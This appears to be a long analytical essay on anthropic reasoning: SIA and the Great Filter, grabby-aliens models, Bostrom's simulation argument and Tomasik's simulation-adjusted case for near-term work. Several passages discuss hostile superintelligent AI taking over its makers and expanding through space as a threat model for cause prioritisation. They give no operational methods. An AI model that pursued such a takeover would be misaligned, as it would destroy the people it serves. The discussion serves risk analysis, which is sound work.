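One early supporter of the argument changed their mind because of timing. *SIA won't doom you* objects that we know roughly how old the galaxy is, so we can't reason as if we could be any civilisation at our stage, whenever it arose. Suppose a thousand civilisations in our galaxy all reached our stage within the last few centuries. None would have had time to spread, so the sky would look empty even if no danger lay ahead. Grace's conclusion therefore needs the extra assumption that many civilisations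 reached our stage long ago. This is reasonable if civilisations are common at all, since many stars are billions of years older than the Sun.

### Why a spreading AI is a poor filter

In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Grace argued that a late filter is a reason to worry less about AI, though it may sound like a reason to worry more. A superintelligent AI that took over from its makers would presumably be better than them at settling other stars. If such takeovers were what usually stopped civilisations like ours, we would see AIs throughout space. She says repressive states and the slow erosion of values are not filters either, because they could ruin a civilisation's future without stopping it from spreading.

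SIA therefore gives no reason to think these dangers more likely, and Grace concluded that anyone who accepts SIA should give risks that could be filters more priority relative to AI. In the example above, suppose that a hostile AI leads the expansion half the time. Accepting SIA lowers the chance that such an AI takes over our civilisation from about 12.5% to 0.1%, and raises the chance that our civilisation ends without anything spreading from 75% to 99.8%.

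*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI) argues that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should worry about a hostile, expanding AI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks such an AI is the main danger should believe that most of the filter is behind us.

Miller (2018) argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that this opposition can make a second piece of bad news welcome. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: a late filter that will certainly destroy us, a dangerous AI that we have an even chance of surviving, or no threat at all. Our chance of destruction is 50%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if there is a late filter as it is otherwise raises that chance to 88%. Equally strong evidence for the dangerous AI then lowers it to 71%, because some of the probability moves from the filter to the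 AI, which we might survive.

It is less clear what someone convinced of a late filter should do. If they are right, the danger has stopped almost every civilisation that met it, and many of those civilisations presumably also noticed the empty sky and took precautions. So an extra million dollars for a standard precaution may do very little. For precautions to make much difference, refuges would have to be much better than those other civilisations built, or the danger would have to be one that few of them thought to look for.

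AI might still be the filter if it destroys its makers and then stays in its own solar system. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests an AI that only wants to stimulate its own reward signal and has little use for other solar systems. In the late-filter universe, 999 civilisations in 1,000 fail to spread, so AI could explain most of those failures only if nearly every AI that replaced its makers also failed to spread. But most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and matter, and even an AI that cares only about its reward signal might want more of both to protect that signal.

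More plausibly, people could use AI to make a weapon, and the resulting disaster could destroy both them and the AI. This would leave the sky empty, as a war or a pandemic would. Grace's argument therefore gives no reason to move money away from preventing this kind of misuse, and might even favour prevention. It lowers the priority only of work on AI that would outlive us and expand.

Other commenters wondered whether hostile AIs might be spreading too fast for us to see. An AI crossing our galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure, so we would have little warning. But the crossing would take only about 100,000 years, so if such AIs were common here, one would almost certainly have arrived long before humans evolved. Our existence is therefore evidence against them, even if we couldn't have seen one coming. Their explanation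 works much better for distant galaxies, where an AI could have been expanding for a billion years without reaching us.

SIA itself is open to doubt. Someone who rejects the reasoning of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher in physics has the same reason to distrust near-certainty about a late filter. SIA also favours the hypothesis that we are simulated, because an advanced civilisation could create vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, perhaps while studying why its own sky is empty. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that this weakens Grace's conclusion, since a civilisation advanced enough to simulate us would have got past the filter.

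### Counting civilisations that expand

Grace's argument doesn't establish how large the shift should be for someone with realistic uncertainty. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) work this out with a model of the whole universe. In the model, civilisations like ours appear at random places, and a fraction *q* of them expand. Each of these spreads in all directions at a constant speed *v*, given as a fraction of the speed of light, and fills every galaxy it reaches, leaving no room for new civilisations. Olson and Ord start with almost no idea how often civilisations appear, so they treat every order of magnitude across a very wide range as equally likely.

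Under SIA, the best universes for producing observers like us have many young civilisations and plenty of empty space for them to appear in. Both are possible only if few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly. The model gives two simple rules for updating prior probabilities:

- for the fraction that expands, P(*q*) becomes proportional to P(*q*)/*q*
- for the speed, P(*v*) becomes proportional to P(*v*)/*v*³

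Speed has a cubed effect because a civilisation that expands twice as fast fills eight times the volume in the same time. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely. SIA favours the slower speed by 9³, or 729 to one, so the slower speed becomes 99.9% likely.

A perfect search of the sky that found no aliens would cancel this shift completely. The table shows what their formulas give for the same two speeds.

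| | 10% of light speed | 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before SIA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after SIA | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Average number of expanding civilisations in view | 999 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a perfect search finds none | 0.1% | 73% |
| Probability after finding none | 50% | 50% |
| Average share of space already occupied, after finding none | 0.1% | 42% |

If aliens expand slowly, we should see many of them long before they arrive, so seeing none is very surprising, whereas we would usually see none if they expand quickly, even though they had already taken a large part of the universe. Astronomers have found no such civilisation, but Olson and Ord leave open how many of these civilisations existing observations would have revealed.

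The result for *q* matters more for existential risk, and searching the sky doesn't change it. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two possibilities: that 90% of civilisations at our stage avoid the disasters that would leave space empty, or that only 10% do. Suppose also that those that avoid them go on to expand. After the update, the pessimistic figure is 90% likely, and the average chance of expansion falls from 50% to 18%. But if the two possible figures were 90% and 80%, the average would fall only from 85% to 84.7%. SIA makes someone who already took a pessimistic view seriously more pessimistic, but has little effect on someone who was confident that we would survive.

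Olson and Ord say that this update increases every independent existential risk that all civilisations at our stage must face. But they define *q* only by whether a civilisation goes on to expand. A hostile AI that filled the galaxies would produce the same expanding sphere as its makers would have, so it seems to count as a success. If so, their result agrees with Grace's. If such an AI takes over a fifth of the civilisations that avoid the quieter disasters, the update lowers the chance that it takes over ours from 10% to 3.6% and raises the chance of a quieter disaster from 50% to 82%. AI's share of the total danger falls from 17% to 4%.

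The model also makes a prediction that people could test fairly soon, which is unusual for anthropic reasoning. Breakthrough Starshot is a project to develop tiny spacecraft that travel at a fifth of the speed of light. Olson and Ord expect that, if SIA is right, such projects will meet unforeseen difficulties. Evidence that much higher speeds are practical would count against their use of SIA, and so against the extra pessimism about our survival.

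Hanson and three co-authors reached a similar picture of the universe without SIA. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) starts from the puzzle that we seem to have appeared very early, given that some stars will last for trillions of years. Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they take, will soon leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

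Their model doesn't require a severe filter ahead of us, because civilisations like ours may simply be very rare. But if we expected even one other quiet civilisation to have ever been active in our galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming grabby would have to be below about one in 10,000. Finding alien ruins nearby would therefore be very bad news about our own chances of becoming grabby.

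The answer depends partly on which anthropic rule one uses. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimates how common civilisations are, given that we see none, and applies a decision-theoretic approach to the question. SIA favours roughly the highest density that doesn't make an empty sky too unlikely, and a total utilitarian who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory acts on much the same figure. In a comment, Carl Shulman, who had worked on similar questions with Bostrom, accepted Finnveden's estimates to within a few orders of magnitude but was less sure of the specific numbers. Tristan Cook's later report, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, compares SIA, SSA and a decision-theoretic approach.

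### If others would settle the space we leave

In Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario, civilisation fills only the Milky Way, so the future they hope to protect would hardly shrink if aliens confined us to 100,000 galaxies. But if humanity dies out quietly, aliens may eventually settle the galaxies we would have taken, and some longtermists argue that this makes preventing extinction worth much less than it seems.

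Let *r* be the share of our possible territory that others would settle in our absence, and *u* the value of what they would do with it, where 1 means as good as what we would do. A quiet extinction then loses a fraction 1 − *ru* of our future's value. A hostile AI that expands is worse because it takes the territory and keeps the others out, so all of that value is lost if the AI's own use of the territory is worthless.

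| Share others would settle (*r*, with *u* = 1) | Loss from quiet extinction | Loss from hostile, expanding AI | AI's loss as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 10 |

On these assumptions, a longtermist should move money from preventing nuclear war and pandemics to preventing an AI takeover. They should also care more about improving humanity's future than about ensuring that we survive. If aliens would settle 90% of our territory in our absence, making a human future 1% better is worth as much as cutting the risk of quiet extinction by about ten percentage points. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also discusses whether modest improvements to civilisation's long-term path could be worth more than reducing existential risk, though for reasons unrelated to aliens.

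An odder consequence is that stopping a hostile AI from leaving the Solar System would be valuable even if it had already killed everyone. If aliens would settle half of the territory we would have settled, and use it as well as we would have, containing the AI would save half the value of our future. It would make no difference to people alive now, whose deaths would be just as bad if aliens replaced us.

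*r* is very uncertain. If top speeds are low, an empty sky means others have taken almost nothing so far, and they may never take much. They may already hold around 40% of space if top speeds are high, and their eventual share would be larger. *u* is even harder to estimate. Someone who thinks any advanced civilisation would come to value roughly the right things will put *u* near one, while someone who thinks what matters depends on particular features of human minds will put it much lower. If *u* is a tenth, even complete replacement removes only a tenth of the loss from extinction. Many of the others might also be hostile AIs that had replaced their makers, which would lower *u* further.

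This argument raises the priority of AI, whereas Grace's lowers it, and someone who accepts SIA may have to apply both. In the example based on Olson and Ord's model, AI's share of the danger fell from 17% to 4%. If others would settle half of our territory and use it as well as we would, AI accounts for about 8% of the expected loss. If they would settle 90%, it accounts for about 31%, which is more than the original 17%. The two effects cancel when *r* is about 78%.

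## How strong is the case that we are simulated?

The simulation argument starts from the computing power that a civilisation past the great filter would have. Such a civilisation might use a little of that power to run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of its own past with conscious inhabitants.

Bostrom assumed that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps neuron by neuron. He estimated that simulating all human mental life so far would take no more than about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate that history a million times every second. These figures cover people's brains but very little of their surroundings. Simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, draw distant stars crudely, fill in microscopic detail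 only when somebody looked, and edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake.

### From a fraction to a probability

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity, *i* the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. In the version of the formula that Carlsmith gives, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is

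*f* = *piN* / (*piN* + 1)

Each civilisation contributes one unsimulated history and, on average, *piN* simulated ones. Suppose there are 10,000 civilisations at our stage, 1% of them mature, and 1% of those run simulations. Then only one civilisation runs simulations. If it runs a million, there are a million simulated histories and 10,000 unsimulated ones, so about 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated.

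| Civilisations that mature | Of those, share that simulate | Simulations each | Simulated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 million | 99% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 million | 50% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1 million | 1% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1 trillion | 99.99% |

A single planet-sized computer could run the trillion simulations in the last row in under two weeks. Because *N* could be so large, *f* is close to one unless *p* or *i* is close to zero. This gives Bostrom's three alternatives: almost no civilisations mature, almost none of the mature ones run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

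The second alternative requires almost complete agreement among advanced civilisations. Even if most of them found such simulations cruel or dull, one exception in a million would be enough to undermine it in the last row. Bostrom concluded that virtually all of them would have to either contain nobody with both the wish and the means to run them, or enforce a ban.

The last step in Bostrom's simulation argument is what he called a bland indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences suggests which group you are in, your credence that you are simulated should be *x*. Carlsmith gives the example of ten people who wake in white rooms, each with a different number from 1 to 10 on their hand. Nine of them are simulated. If your number is 3, you were equally likely to get it whether or not you are simulated,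 so you should be 90% confident that you are.

People often object that we might come first, before any simulations have been run. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that nobody, simulated or not, can tell which generation they belong to, and that if everyone guessed they came first, almost everyone would be wrong.

### A bug and its repair

The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have about as many people before maturity as those that don't. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that this could be badly wrong. In the example above, suppose each of the 9,999 civilisations that run no simulations has a thousand times as many people as the one that does. The formula still gives 99%, but the true figure is about 9%.

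Their first repair is to assume that the difference isn't astronomically large, and they show that the three alternatives still follow if it is no more than a factor of a million. This is a weak assumption. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they start, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people to violate it. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years.

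The second repair counts only people at our point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts, so long-lived civilisations no longer dominate the count. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports further mistakes in both repaired versions, found while trying to write them in formal logic, and concludes that the corrected arguments are much less impressive. These disputes are about how to calculate *f*, but the philosophical problems start with the evidence for the numbers that go into it.

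### Does the argument need facts about computers?

Bostrom's figures for computing power come from science done in the world we see. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* (2013), objects that the argument requires us to accept this science's findings about the limits of computation while doubting its findings about our own physical make-up. In the simulations Bostrom describes that need less computing power, the stars are fake. Yet the evidence that stars are real seems at least as good as the evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do.

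A related objection is that the argument undermines itself. If we are simulated, the computers running the simulation are in an outside world that we have never observed, and our physics may not apply there.

Bostrom replied in 2025 by taking the two cases separately. If we are simulated, the third alternative is true, whatever we know about the world outside. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds. This is a good defence of the three-way conclusion, but it can't show that the third alternative is likely, because it takes our evidence to be sound only on the supposition that we aren't simulated, which leaves only the first two alternatives.

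Carlsmith avoids relying on the computing figures. He calls arguments that treat them as very likely "Type 1", and prefers a "Type 2" argument, which claims only that if most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated, then we probably are too. Assuming there are 999,999 simulated people of this kind for each unsimulated one, we should give only a one-in-a-million probability to being unsimulated. This rules out believing both that our descendants may well run vast numbers of ancestor simulations and that we are certainly not in one, a combination many people would find natural.

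Carlsmith uses a story to answer the obvious objection that no simulation would copy certain details, such as the exact books on one's shelf. A scientist enters a room containing a scanner and a button. If she isn't simulated, pressing the button will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like hers, each about to press a similar button. She plans to press it, so it would be strange for her to feel sure that she is the original.

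Suppose the scanner has a small fault, so the simulated people see different random specks of light in their field of vision. If the specks she sees proved that she was the original, she should become less confident of that when a student tells her in a note that the scanner now copies the specks perfectly. But the news hardly seems to matter. Books on a shelf are like the specks, since they are no more likely to appear in an unsimulated life than in a simulated one.

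It is less clear where this reasoning stops. Carlsmith imagines a government that will only ever simulate squid people with tentacle arms. Anyone with human hands would seem not to be in one of these simulations, but perhaps lions are simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid, and Carlsmith sees no reason to consider that less likely in advance. His best guess is that the argument works here too, though he finds this counterintuitive and would like a principled place to draw the line. A reader who is sure the squid case is absurd has some reason to distrust the argument in the ordinary case.

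### What should give way?

The Type 2 argument shows that some beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them to give up. Carlsmith starts with someone who is sure they aren't simulated but gives a 20% chance that most people who seem to live early in history are simulated. He then sets out several ways to make these beliefs consistent, three of which are in the table.

| | Before | Accept being simulated | Reject the simulations | Doubt the computing figures too |
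|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most such people are simulated | 20% | 20% | about 0% | 16% |
| We are simulated | about 0% | 20% | about 0% | 36% |
| The computing figures are right | 99% | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| The stars we see are real | about 100% | 80% | about 100% | 64% |

The first repair is close to Bostrom's own approach. The second preserves common sense, but Carlsmith finds it dogmatic, like the scientist's conclusion that her button must be broken because otherwise she would probably be simulated. The third allows for the idea that simulated people would know little about the computers running them. Carlsmith doesn't know which repair is right, and the argument itself isn't enough to determine it.

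In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues for a much stronger conclusion, that we are far more likely to be simulated than not. His argument uses the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people that we should expect *if we are not simulated*. Suppose that in that case there is a 99% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 1% chance that there will be a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is then ten million. In a world with a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one, we must be a billion times likelier to be simulated than not. Such worlds account for 1% of the probability that we are unsimulated, so overall we must be at least ten million times likelier to be simulated than not.

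This reasoning leads to near-certainty of being simulated even where simulations seem very unlikely to be run. Carlsmith imagines a world in which they seem impossibly expensive, everyone has sworn never to run them, and an asteroid is about to kill everybody. Expert forecasters, who assume they aren't simulated, still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity survives and runs a billion billion ancestor simulations. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then a billion to one, so people in this world should apparently be almost certain that they are simulated.

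Carlsmith replies that the forecasters' figure comes from people who haven't taken the simulation argument into account. Once we take it into account, some of our old beliefs have to change, and we don't have to keep the 1% in the first example fixed. We can move nearly all of it to the possibility that we are simulated, which leaves us 99% confident that we aren't.

This answer works, but anyone who accepts it must believe that, if we aren't simulated, the chance that our descendants create simulated people on that scale is only about one in a hundred billion. That is oddly confident about what a future civilisation will do with its computers, and nothing we know about computers or people supports it. Carlsmith grants that a high expected ratio and some doubt about being simulated both look reasonable, and that at least one of them must be revised. Thomas's argument is therefore a reason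 to be less comfortable with assigning a low probability to being simulated, though it doesn't prove that the probability is high.

Most published estimates are moderate. In his original paper, Bostrom suggested dividing probability roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated. Carlsmith quotes a 2008 list of answers in which Bostrom put the probability "in 20%-region, perhaps, maybe". By 2025, Bostrom would say only that he assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability", partly because a specific number could suggest false precision. Harris (2023) reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that the philosopher David Chalmers gave roughly 25% in 2022.

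These figures are judgements about how likely the first two alternatives are. The figures' similarity is weak evidence because everyone is working from the same argument. Bostrom observes that people often accept the argument and then say it is obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many, if not all, of them are overconfident.

### Reasons to go lower

In his 2026 blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the indifference principle. We rightly give almost no credence to the possibility that the whole world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, even though we can't rule it out. Schwarz thinks we should also give almost no credence to a hidden layer of reality beneath our own, even if such layers exist and contain many people whose experiences are just like ours. He adds that most programs that can produce experiences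 would produce ones more broken and chaotic than his.

Schwarz admits that this begs the question against someone who believes that we are simulated, and says that we shouldn't try to argue with a sceptic on the sceptic's own terms. That seems fair for plum jam, which nothing in our evidence suggests. It is harder to accept for the scientist with the button, who built the machine herself and expects it to work. On his view, she should apparently remain confident that she is the original, and so should each of the billion people she creates. His point about chaotic experiences also has little force if civilisations run simulations to study their past, because they would want those simulations to be coherent.

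Harris accepts more of Bostrom's reasoning and argues that the second alternative is probably true. Simulated people who become advanced enough may run their own simulations, whose inhabitants may do the same. Each layer uses some of the finite computing power in basement reality, the one level that isn't simulated. A civilisation that starts a new layer therefore risks overloading the system it depends on, or provoking somebody at a lower level into switching it off. No civilisation can be sure that it isn't simulated, so each has a selfish reason not to run simulations. Harris adds that, unlike with climate change, a civilisation can protect itself without waiting for others to cooperate.

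This is a sensible reason to move some credence towards the second alternative, but almost every mature civilisation would have to accept it. If 1% of civilisations mature and each one that runs simulations runs a million, 99.99% of the mature ones must refuse to run any to bring the simulated fraction down to a half. The warning also becomes weaker as more civilisations heed it, because simulations become rarer and each civilisation has less reason to think that it lives in one. Simulators could also prevent runaway layers of simulations by restricting or ending simulated civilisations that begin to use too much computing power, as Bostrom suggests. They would still have to worry about what their own simulators, if any, would tolerate.

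The same reasoning affects what we should conclude if people ever build such simulations. Bostrom wrote in his original paper that this would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated. Harris points out that it would also be evidence against our living in a simulation where no further simulations can be built, which may be the most common kind. Thomas also rejects the common view that finding many simulations would make it likelier that we are in one.

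In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued from the physics of our universe that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom answers that Vazza's critique assumes a complete simulation, whereas simulators need only make the world look real to the people inside it. Video games already generate scenery only where a player goes. The physics outside the simulation might also allow far more powerful computers than ours does. Even then, the same computing power could run far more simplified simulations than complete ones, so if we are simulated, we are probably in a simplified one.

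This is enough to answer an objection based on the computing power needed to simulate a whole universe. But it makes Birch's complaint harder to dismiss, because the less computing power a simulation uses, the more of our science is wrong about the things around us. Someone who relies on a simulation that needs less computing power therefore has a stronger reason to prefer Carlsmith's form of the argument, which doesn't depend on the computing figures.

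### Is working on AI evidence of being simulated?

Another argument applies especially to people who work on AI. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a forum post that its author calls rushed and very speculative, assumes that superintelligent AI will be the most important event in history. If you are among the first thousand people to try to influence that event, you are in a position shared by only about one in 100 million of the people born so far.

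In a simulation, this might be much less surprising. A superintelligent AI may want to know what other AIs it could meet, and it could learn about them by simulating how they came to exist. It would run the most influential moments many times, with small changes. *Our Reality* describes a similar motive for an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Such an AI would simulate evolved creatures like us to estimate what its rivals value and how much to spend on weapons.

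Being an early worker on AI could greatly raise someone's credence that they are simulated. Suppose they start with a 20% credence, and think that one simulated person in a thousand is an early AI worker, compared with one unsimulated person in 100 million. Learning that they are an early AI worker would multiply the odds that they are simulated by 100,000, making them more than 99.99% sure of it.

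*Are we so good to simulate* questions whether anyone would devote that much computing power to us, and a commenter there answers that it would take very little. The commenter guesses, with great uncertainty, that simulations for science or trade account for more than one part in 100,000 of all experience, and that perhaps half of these are set at roughly our point in history. In a future of 10²⁴ minds, that would be about 50 million simulated people for every human who has lived so far. But a superintelligent AI might learn what it needed from cruder models with nobody conscious inside them, and the guess is not strong evidence against this.

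A reply from 2026 is that people who encounter this argument are a selected group. The same curiosity leads them to read about simulations and to take an interest in AI, so it is no coincidence that the argument seems to describe them. Commenters on the original post made the related point that everybody's life is improbable in some way, and that a person called Alex, for example, shouldn't be amazed to have that name.

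These replies remove some but not all of the surprise. Selection explains why readers of the argument tend to be close to AI, but not why a particular person is one of those readers instead of one of the billions who aren't. And someone who knew the whole of history in advance would have marked out AI's inventors as special, so the importance of AI isn't a detail that people pick out afterwards, as a name would be.

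A more serious problem is that, for anyone who already accepts Bostrom's argument, working on AI may add almost nothing to the probability of being simulated. An AI researcher and an office cleaner might both give a 20% chance to a world where simulators run all of human history a million times and, for each run, simulate the lives of AI researchers a million more times. In that world, the cleaner has about a one in a million chance of being unsimulated, and the researcher about one in a trillion. But both should still give about 20% to being simulated, because each would almost certainly be simulated in that world.

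Their answers differ if simulators run only the lives of AI researchers and fake everyone else. The researcher's probability of being simulated is still about 20%, while the cleaner's falls to almost nothing. In these examples, being close to AI is mainly evidence about what sort of simulation one might be in, and it doesn't raise the researcher's probability above 20%.

Near-certainty would require the researcher's position to raise the 20% itself. The forum post gets this result from SSA, under which a random observer is likely to be a simulated AI researcher if most observers are. But Carlsmith notes that SSA can also count heavily against worlds full of simulations. Mature civilisations would probably have many more ordinary citizens than simulated ancestors, so a random observer there should expect to be a citizen surrounded by advanced technology. Whether the researcher's position favours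 such a world therefore depends on whether the reference class includes those citizens. The doomsday argument depends on the same unsettled choice of reference class.

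## If we may be simulated, does helping soon gain on shaping the far future?

Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out how the chance that we are simulated should affect where people put their money and effort. Tomasik thinks most simulations of a period like ours are probably short, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. If so, when a person helps others soon, copies of that person do the same in a great many simulations. Work aimed at the far future can succeed only in basement reality, the one that isn't simulated, because a far future is unlikely to follow in the simulations.

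Tomasik uses "far-future fanaticism" to mean the view that near-term benefits are negligible except as a means to far-future ones. He says he probably held something like this view from about 2006 to 2013. He started thinking about simulations because of a post by Pablo Stafforini, who argued that extinction is much less serious than it seems if our descendants might run ancestor simulations.

Tomasik cares most about reducing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody settled space, so his examples don't concern human survival. His near-term example is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His far-future example is spreading the idea that detailed simulations of ecosystems are wrong because the simulated animals would suffer. The same comparison applies to any two projects whose benefits come at such different times.

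### From copies to a ratio

Tomasik measures experience in units of one year of a typical human life. Animals count too, at a lower rate if their mental lives are simpler. His ratio uses five quantities:

- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, meaning roughly the next century or two.
- *N* is the average amount of experience that a civilisation at our stage goes on to create, counting those that die out first.
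- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
- *D* is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future at all.
- *F* is the fraction of far-future experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets almost ready to settle space.

The value of far-future work divided by the value of near-term work is then

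*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

For each real planet at our stage, there are *F* × *N*/*E* simulated ones, so the chance of being on a real planet is *E*/(*E* + *F* × *N*). On a real planet, far-future work can affect *N* units of experience, each worth *T* × *D*. Near-term work can affect *E* units whether the planet is real or simulated. The ratio is therefore *N* × *T* × *D* times the chance of being on a real planet, divided by *E*. This assumes that simulators simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how often it really occurs.

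If there are no such simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to the size of the future, but if there are some, the growth eventually stops. The table uses Tomasik's guesses that *T* × *D* is 10 and that *F* is one in a million.

| Size of the far future relative to the near term (*N*/*E*) | Simulated planets per real one | Far-future lead without simulations | Far-future lead with simulations |
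|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 million | 1 | 10 million | 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10³¹ | 10 million |

Once *F* is well above *E*/*N*, a larger future hardly strengthens the case for shaping the far future. If the future is a thousand times larger, a thousand times as much is at stake. But there are also a thousand times as many simulated planets for each real one, so we are a thousand times less likely to be on a real one.

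Tomasik also does the calculation in the spirit of anthropic decision theory, in which you choose for all your copies at once. The simulation argument then leaves the value of far-future work unchanged, because some of the copies are in basement reality and succeed there. It makes near-term work far more valuable, because that work succeeds on every planet that has a copy. In the last row of the table, far-future work is worth 10³¹ times as much as helping on a single planet and near-term work 10²⁴ times as much, so far-future work is still ten million times as valuable.

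### How firm are the inputs?

Tomasik acknowledges that his figures are guesses. To estimate *D*, he imagines being 75% sure that a project will soon reduce the number of wild animals, with a 25% chance that it will increase it, which leaves a net 50%. On many far-future questions he would be only about 53% sure, which leaves a net 6%, so he divides by ten. He divides by another hundred because later generations may undo the work and the AI systems eventually in control may not keep the values people tried to give them. This makes *D* one in a thousand.

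For *T*, he supposes that 0.01% of far-future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ordinary experience on Earth, which gives 10,000. For *F*, he supposes that there might be a 0.05% chance that our descendants put 20% of their resources, measured in experience, into ancestor simulations, which averages one part in 10,000. He then guesses that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before a civilisation settles space, since simulators may be just as interested in the origin of life or in prehistory. He chose higher figures than he thinks most likely because unlikely extremes can dominate an average.

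With these figures, shaping the far future still beats helping soon by ten million to one, but other figures give very different results. The table keeps *D* at one in a thousand and uses an assumed future size of 10³⁰ times the near term.

| *T* | *F* | Value of far-future work relative to near-term work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One in a million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10³¹ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
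| 1 | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

In the last row, near-term work comes out ahead by ten to one, which requires *F* to be larger than *T* × *D*. On Tomasik's figures, *T* × *D* is 10, and *F* is a fraction that can't exceed 1, so near-term work can't come out ahead however many simulations there are. To favor it, one also has to think that far-future experience is less intense than he assumes, or harder to influence.

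Tomasik says *T* would be closer to 1 if advanced civilisations run simulations mostly for science and history, and closer to his high figure if many want intense experiences for their own sake. Civilisations that care a lot about history are also the most likely to simulate their past, so the low *T* and high *F* in the last row may well go together.

*D* might also be much smaller than one in a thousand. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) uses two formal models to examine whether the far future is so hard to predict that near-term effects should mainly decide what we do. That worry doesn't depend on simulations, but the two reinforce each other, because simulations limit how far an astronomical *N* can make up for a tiny *D*. Without simulations, and with Tomasik's *T*, *D* would have to be below about 10⁻³⁴ for near-term help to matter more. If *F* is one in a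 million, *D* only has to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

Tomasik concluded that shaping the far future is probably still more valuable than helping soon, though by much less than a fanatic would think, and that it was too early to be sure. He favoured a mix of near-term work, far-future work and research into questions like this one. He granted that someone who strictly maximised expected value might choose mostly far-future work.

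### Acting as if we are unsimulated

Many longtermists would answer that they can ignore all this. Nobody can be certain of being simulated, and our choices have astronomical stakes only if we are in basement reality, so we should act as if we are. Tomasik quotes a joke by Michael Vassar that makes the same point: if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon.

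The reply would fail if we knew that *F* was one in a million. Our chance of being in basement reality would then be only 10⁻²⁴, and the ratio already includes the huge stakes there. But we don't know *F*. Perhaps no advanced civilisation runs simulations like this, in which case we are certainly unsimulated. Even a small chance of that could make the expected stakes astronomical again.

Tomasik answers that the reply treats a person as only one of their copies. Someone who decides for all their copies can also have an astronomical effect through near-term work, because their good deeds are repeated on every simulated planet. He thinks his argument needs only a modest probability of many simulations, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%.

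The two ways of doing the calculation give the same answer when *F* is known, but different answers when it isn't. In the next table, either there are no simulations or *F* is one in a million. The middle column is for a person who considers only what they themselves cause. This person uses SSA, with a reference class of people who seem to live at our stage, so the number of such people doesn't affect which possibility they believe.

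| Chance that there are no simulations | Far-future lead, counting one's own effects | Far-future lead, deciding for all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| 1% | 10²⁹ | 10⁷ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 99% | 10³¹ | 10⁹ |

The act-as-if reply is therefore right for people who reason as in the middle column, and almost any doubt about simulations is enough for them. It is wrong for people who decide for all their copies. It is also wrong for anyone who uses SIA, even if they count only their own effects, because SIA makes them nearly certain that they live in a world full of simulations, so the figures in the last column apply to them.

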